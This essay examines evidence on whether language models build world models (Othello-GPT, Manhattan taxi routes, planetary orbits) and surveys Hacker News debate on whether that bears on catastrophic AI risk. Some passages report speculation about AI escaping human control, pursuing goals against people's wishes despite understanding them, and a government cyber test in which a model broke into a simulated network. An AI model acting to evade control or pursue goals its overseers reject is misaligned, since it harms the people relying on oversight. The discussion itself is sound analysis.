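Melanie Mitchell's remaining doubt is about how Othello-GPT works out the board. She discusses a 2024 project in which student researchers found many narrow rules inside the model. One rule, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. These rules can be wrong or contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board. She compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers once used to predict the planets. A person who understands Othello could switch to a 10×10 board, but rules about specific squares such as A4 and B4 would be useless there.

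The interventions still show, despite the students' finding, that the network uses the board once it has computed it. Updating the board one move at a time, as a person would, takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. Many small rules working in parallel may therefore be close to the best it can do.

People disagree partly because they define "world model" differently. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) counts an internal representation as a world model if it is enough to reconstruct the hidden state, such as the board. Melanie Mitchell also wants it to be abstract and easy to use for new questions. Othello-GPT meets the *MetaOthello* definition, but nobody has shown that it meets Mitchell's.

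Chawla and colleagues found some evidence of abstraction. They trained single networks on two versions of Othello, such as the usual game and one in which the player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe trained on one game could change the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another test, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two internal boards looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set of directions, after which their similarity was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical. The network's representation of the board therefore wasn't tied to particular tokens. However, the network had trained on both games, so this doesn't show that it could handle a new board size.

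Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. With the full synthetic data, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, although the rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when they had to predict two moves in a row. The researchers also found that the models' internal features were similar to one another, and called this stronger evidence than earlier studies had provided. It looks weaker, because models can resemble each other without representing a board, and the researchers made no interventions. The versions they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and still chose illegal moves 24–38% of the time on synthetic games.

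### A map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against world models comes from a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network, trained on the shortest routes, found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

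Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis have reached the same corner and are going to the same destination, the same turns should be open to both. The network trained on random walks through the city passed this test only half the time, and the shortest-route network passed 10% of the time. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

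In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could identify its location from the activations at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used this information, they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to a corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that led from the new corner to the destination, which it never did without the change.

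The errors arose because the network lost track of the taxi's position, which can happen even with an accurate map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current one weakens when a taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its goal. That situation almost never occurred in the training rides but often did in the 2024 tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

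This changes the verdict on only one of the networks. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, so the earlier verdict on it looks right. The Othello results are similar. In the 2024 study, the network trained on random games passed the tests for equivalent positions, while the one trained on championship games failed. Random play exposes a network to situations that sensible play avoids, which may explain the difference. But the random datasets were also larger, and Karvonen's chess network learned the board from 16 million human games.

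### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without finding the explanation a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead produced a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

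A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions alone. That might have explained its errors, but Vafa and colleagues had supplied two force values for each test system. Only the distance varied after that, and the answers still didn't follow the law. Training rewarded the network for accurate positions, and it could predict orbits from their shape, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done decades before Newton explained the orbits.

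In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, training networks to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its version often had the same legal moves as the right one, which suggests that the networks had learned enough of the board to choose a move and little more. They also found evidence that this learning was still useful for a new task, deciding which colour had more discs. A network that had already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

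### From a board game to a chatbot

Othello-GPT shows that training a network to predict the next item in a sequence can produce an internal model of whatever generated the sequence, and that the network can use this model in situations that were not in its training data. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't rule out such a model. Bender and Koller's octopus might have built one too, if the messages contained enough information.

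Othello-GPT doesn't show whether ordinary text contains enough information to model the world. Othello moves determine the board completely, and 20 million random games cover the possibilities fairly evenly, but people write selectively and leave out what their readers can already see. The experiment also doesn't address grounding, which is how a word comes to refer to a physical object such as a coconut, because the Othello board is made of symbols.

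Researchers therefore have to examine general LLMs directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it represented Texas internally before answering Austin, and they could manipulate that step. The same study found the rhyme planning mentioned earlier, in which rhymes chosen in advance shaped the whole line. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary of the work, reports that the model used several parallel paths for mental arithmetic. That sounds more like the student researchers' collection of rules than the method children learn at school.

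These are small pieces of a very large system, and Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. An LLM could have a good internal model of American geography and a poor one of bottle caps. Behaviour alone may not show whether an internal model is good, since the Manhattan network gave bad directions while using a good map. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single solution, yet it often treated two equivalent sets of clues as if they allowed different arrangements. Nobody has yet looked inside GPT-4 to find out whether it lacked a consistent model of the seats or had one and failed to use it.

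## How does a commenter's view of understanding affect their view of AI risk?

On Hacker News, a commenter's view on whether language models understand does not determine their view of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Some people infer that a system that only repeats patterns cannot do much harm, usually meaning harm of this kind. But commenters who agree about understanding disagree about the risk, and some share the same fear despite disagreeing about understanding.

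### Four combinations of views

In a 2023 blog post, *Quips are what I've got*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued with a reader who called GPT a hoax. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in building larger models, and some sceptics supported it. Aaronson replied that if LLMs are mere "stochastic parrots", and making them bigger won't change that, there would seem to be little danger and no reason to pause. He was describing what the reader's view implied, not his own view.

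archon1410 made a similar move in July 2025, in a thread about *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The essay concerned Elon Musk and his AI. archon1410 answered that an unintelligent parrot, which seemed to be Marcus's view of LLMs, was "more likely to hinder than help with one's plan for world domination".

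Other people think LLMs are dangerous because they understand nothing. In the July 2026 thread about Bender's interview, one commenter wrote that people project a mind onto anything that uses language, and that the 2021 paper had warned of this danger. The commenter was replying to someone who believed LLMs understand, and said that person seemed to have "fallen for it". godelski, who works on the design of AI systems, wrote in August 2025 that the current danger comes from handing decisions to machines, and expected this to become less of a problem once machines had the kind of intelligence that people and animals have.

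myrmidon was much more impressed by AI and more worried about losing control of it. In an October 2025 thread that mohi-kalantari started, *You are the scariest monster in the woods*, myrmidon argued that evolution had produced human thought by brute force, so there was no reason why engineers could not produce it in silicon. Companies would hand decisions to AI as soon as it was profitable, and people "might simply not be willing to pull the plug" in time.

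Aerroon replied that LLMs have no agency because they keep nothing after giving an answer, so they cannot work towards a long-term goal. messe answered that an LLM only needs to be able to read and write a file. observationist thought notes were a poor substitute for learning, because they leave the network's internal numbers unchanged, but guessed that current models would need only a few new design ideas to learn continuously. On the question of control, messe has the stronger point, because a person who forms no new memories can still carry out a plan by reading yesterday's diary, and a program can do the same with a file. In the same thread, santadays called it worrying that developers might train models to pursue goals, and mediaman replied that they were already doing so through reinforcement learning.

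A commenter can also expect very capable AI and fear its owners more than the AI. In the thread about Marcus's essay, OgsyedIE dismissed the hope that AI might never exceed human intelligence, since a company could run fifty human-level AIs at fifty times human speed. Each year they would do 2,500 years of one person's work, if they lost nothing by working together. But OgsyedIE thought people neglected a scenario in which a few hundred human owners use AI to eliminate everyone else, through "an incremental slippery slope of good business sense". lijok put p(doom) at 100%, because once anyone worked out how to build superintelligence, a single person could steal the method and build a malevolent version.

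Some commenters worry about misuse without taking a position on whether language models understand. phillipcarter wanted the thread to drop the science fiction and discuss a billionaire who, in phillipcarter's view, was already using LLMs for information warfare. The effectiveness of propaganda doesn't depend on whether the program that wrote it understood it.

### The parrot authors and the pause letter

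The pause letter that Aaronson was discussing came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. In March 2023 it called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. The paper's four authors objected within days, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google.)

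They wrote that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three harms they named: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

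The authors deny that language models understand. They take harm from AI seriously, but not catastrophic risk. Part of their argument is that people who talk about an AI as an agent may blame it for what its builders did. That is a good reason to hold builders accountable, but it doesn't show that builders will always be able to control what they build. The authors also argue that talk of apocalypse distracts from present harms. It may, but some policies would help with both. For example, requiring companies to disclose how they train and test their models would be useful to people worried about either bias or extinction.

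The two camps also have more in common than the statement suggests. The few hundred owners OgsyedIE describes are an extreme case of power concentrated among a few people. The statement attributes the race to build larger systems to the profit motive, and myrmidon expects the same motive to make people give up control.

### Does the phrase make people complacent?

Users argued about this directly in July 2026. One asked which term now looked less accurate, "artificial intelligence" or "stochastic parrot". Another, who favoured an immediate global pause in AI research and development, responded by asking which way of thinking had led to more productive research and which had better predicted what LLMs would be able to do. Someone objected that Bender was discussing how the systems work and whether it is wise to deploy them, rather than what they can do.

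The pause supporter replied that the words still shape expectations, and asked who would have made better forecasts in 2020, someone who thought of LLMs as artificial intelligence or someone who thought of them as stochastic parrots. The supporter called the phrase "stochastic parrots" "very dangerous" because people read more into it than its original, narrow technical description. The supporter argued that if LLMs are only "spicy autocomplete", then "there's nothing serious to worry about", and that opponents of AI who dismiss its future abilities will be unable to prevent the worst outcomes.

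A defender of the parrot view answered the question about predictions with "parrots, and it's not even close". The defender said believers in machine intelligence had forecast the end of all white-collar work, a universal basic income and "a literal robot god", and none of these had arrived. The defender also accused critics of misreading the 2021 paper while ignoring their own side's failures. The user thought that progress in the models themselves had mostly stalled, and that the latest ones made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-3.5, only less often. The user also argued that the parrot view was better for science because it encourages sceptical testing.

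The pause supporter is right that the phrase can make people underestimate LLMs. Bender and Koller expected that no model trained only on text would be able to do simple arithmetic. But nobody in the thread produced evidence about opponents of AI in general. Another commenter thought that most people who used the phrase to criticise AI in 2026 meant it as shorthand for social and environmental objections. People who oppose a data centre because of its electricity use don't need an accurate forecast of what its models will do. The supporter's warning applies to people whose plan depends on AI turning out to be useless.

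The pause supporter had asked about capabilities, but the parrot view's defender responded with a list of predictions about society. Someone can believe that LLMs reason without expecting a basic income. The defender also chose the most extreme forecasts from one side and named none from the other. The parrot view did worse on capabilities. LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad a year before the exchange, and three months after it an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture. The defender was right that social change had been much slower than the enthusiasts promised, and a forecast of what AI can do is a poor guide to how quickly employers will reorganise around it.

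The remark about mistakes becoming rarer helps the pause supporter's case more than the defender's. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes the job 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps finishes it 90% of the time. Even if both make the same kinds of mistakes, the second model can do work that nobody would have trusted to the first.

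### From "no understanding" to "no catastrophe"

The reassuring inference needs four premises:

1. LLMs do not understand what they write.
2. Further development will not change this.
3. A system without understanding cannot do anything dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. AI can cause a catastrophe only through dangerous abilities of its own.

If all four premises are true and use "understand" in the same sense, AI built on LLMs cannot cause a catastrophe. But it is hard to find one sense that makes them all true. If understanding means having an internal model of a subject and using it, Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the first premise, at least for a board game. If it means having experiences, or words that connect to physical things, the first premise may well be true, but it is hard to see why a system would need those to do dangerous work. Any such lack did not stop OpenAI's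 model from proving the local smoothing conjecture.

The second premise is a forecast, and Aaronson stated it as a condition. Bender and Koller's argument cannot support that forecast, because they exempted systems that learn from more than text. Developers already train LLMs on the results of running programs, and they can add cameras, robots or methods not yet invented.

Tests of dangerous abilities bear on the third premise. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with its safeguards disabled and nobody defending the network. The testers could count the break-ins without deciding whether the model understood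 networks.

godelski goes further and argues that a lack of understanding could itself cause a disaster. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it uses up everything, including people, to make more of them. godelski wrote that such an AI "doesn't even require real thinking". A generally intelligent one would realise that nobody wants to die for paperclips, a point godelski credits to Melanie Mitchell. This is a good objection to the third premise, but it makes intelligence sound safer than it is. A burglar understands perfectly well that the owner wants to keep the television. An AI could likewise know what people want and still pursue something else.

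The fourth premise leaves out what people do with AI and what they believe about it. In the October 2025 thread, bithive123 argued that an AI has no more agency than a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers when shaken, and that we wouldn't call the toy an agent even if someone made money by obeying it. But a government that obeyed one in a nuclear crisis could start a war, even though the toy isn't an agent. godelski's example involves even less machine ability. If one country believes that a rival is about to build a decisive AI weapon, it may attack first, whether or not the belief is true. godelski compares this to Project Stargate, the American research into psychic powers in the 1970s, which by godelski's account began after a tabloid reported that the Russians were doing the same. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that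 AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make dangers such as climate change worse.

None of this makes a catastrophe likely. godelski thinks the probability is "quite low" but takes the risk seriously because the harm would be so great: "All that matters is the probability is not approximately zero." That goes too far, because the size of the probability matters too. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. Both are worth preventing, but the larger risk would justify much greater sacrifices. godelski also complained that predictions of doom push countries to race. empiricus replied that such predictions are probably the only argument for countries to slow down together.

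The opposite inference, from understanding to danger, has gaps too. A system could understand chemistry very well but have no access to a laboratory and no goal that requires hurting anyone, and its operator might be able to switch it off. To get from understanding to loss of control, myrmidon also has to claim that developers will build AI that pursues goals, that companies will give it power, and that nobody will take the power back. Two people who agreed about understanding could still disagree about all three claims, which are as much about training and business as about minds.

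### What the sentiment figures measure

Nobody has measured how views of understanding relate to views of risk on Hacker News, but Zach Perkel, who works at the AI company Fractal, has measured sentiment about AI there. He analysed the 24,910 posts that reached the site's top ten between 1 January 2019 and 15 August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that 27% of the AI posts were negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the first half of the third. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* reports that Perkel used a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the analysis and that 52% of the AI posts in the whole study were positive.

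For comparison, Dubach sampled posts on every subject in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, updated in March 2026, and found nearly two thirds of them negative. The two studies used different classifiers, so their figures don't show that AI is a less negative subject than others. Dubach also found that six classifiers disagreed about how to sort the posts, though all leaned negative. Negative posts in the sample averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. Since votes help to lift a post into the top ten, Perkel's selection may contain a larger share of negative posts than the site as a whole.

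In an April Fools' project covering a longer period, *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN*, easygenes (2026) set out to check a personal impression that the site had become gloomier. An AI judge scored top posts and their top comments since 2010 for "disgruntled" pessimism about AI, making over 300,000 judgments. The scores had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT came out and had reached an all-time high, so easygenes concluded that the site had become gloomier. Some of the rise may reflect the growing number of AI stories, which in Perkel's count went from 39 in the first quarter of 2019 to 337 in half a quarter of 2025.

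Neither project recorded whether people thought LLMs understand. A post complaining that chatbots write useless code and a post warning that they will soon replace every programmer are both negative about AI, but their writers disagree about what LLMs can do. The negative share could therefore rise because more people think LLMs are parrots, because more people think they aren't, or for an unrelated reason such as electricity prices. The figures cannot show that one belief causes the other, or even that the same people hold both.

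Reading the threads can't replace a survey either. In mid-2026 the site's moderator, dang, explained why users with opposite opinions are each convinced that Hacker News is against them. People are more likely to notice comments they dislike, and those comments make a stronger impression. Hacker News is "a statistical cloud", dang wrote, but two or three comments, or even one, can permanently fix someone's view of it. The effect is stronger there than on sites where people choose whom to follow, because everyone reads the same threads. dang recalled someone who tried to prove how nasty Hacker News was by linking to a vile reply that was actually from Twitter.

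johnfn objected that the hostility over AI really was different. As an enthusiast for the programming language TypeScript, johnfn had met plenty of criticism of the language, but nobody had called johnfn a bad engineer for liking it, as people did over AI. dang thought stronger feelings about AI explained the difference. They could both be right, since people can exaggerate how common an insult is and still have received it. myrmidon's comment has the same limits as evidence: it proves that one person expects AI to escape control, and can't tell anyone how many other users agree.
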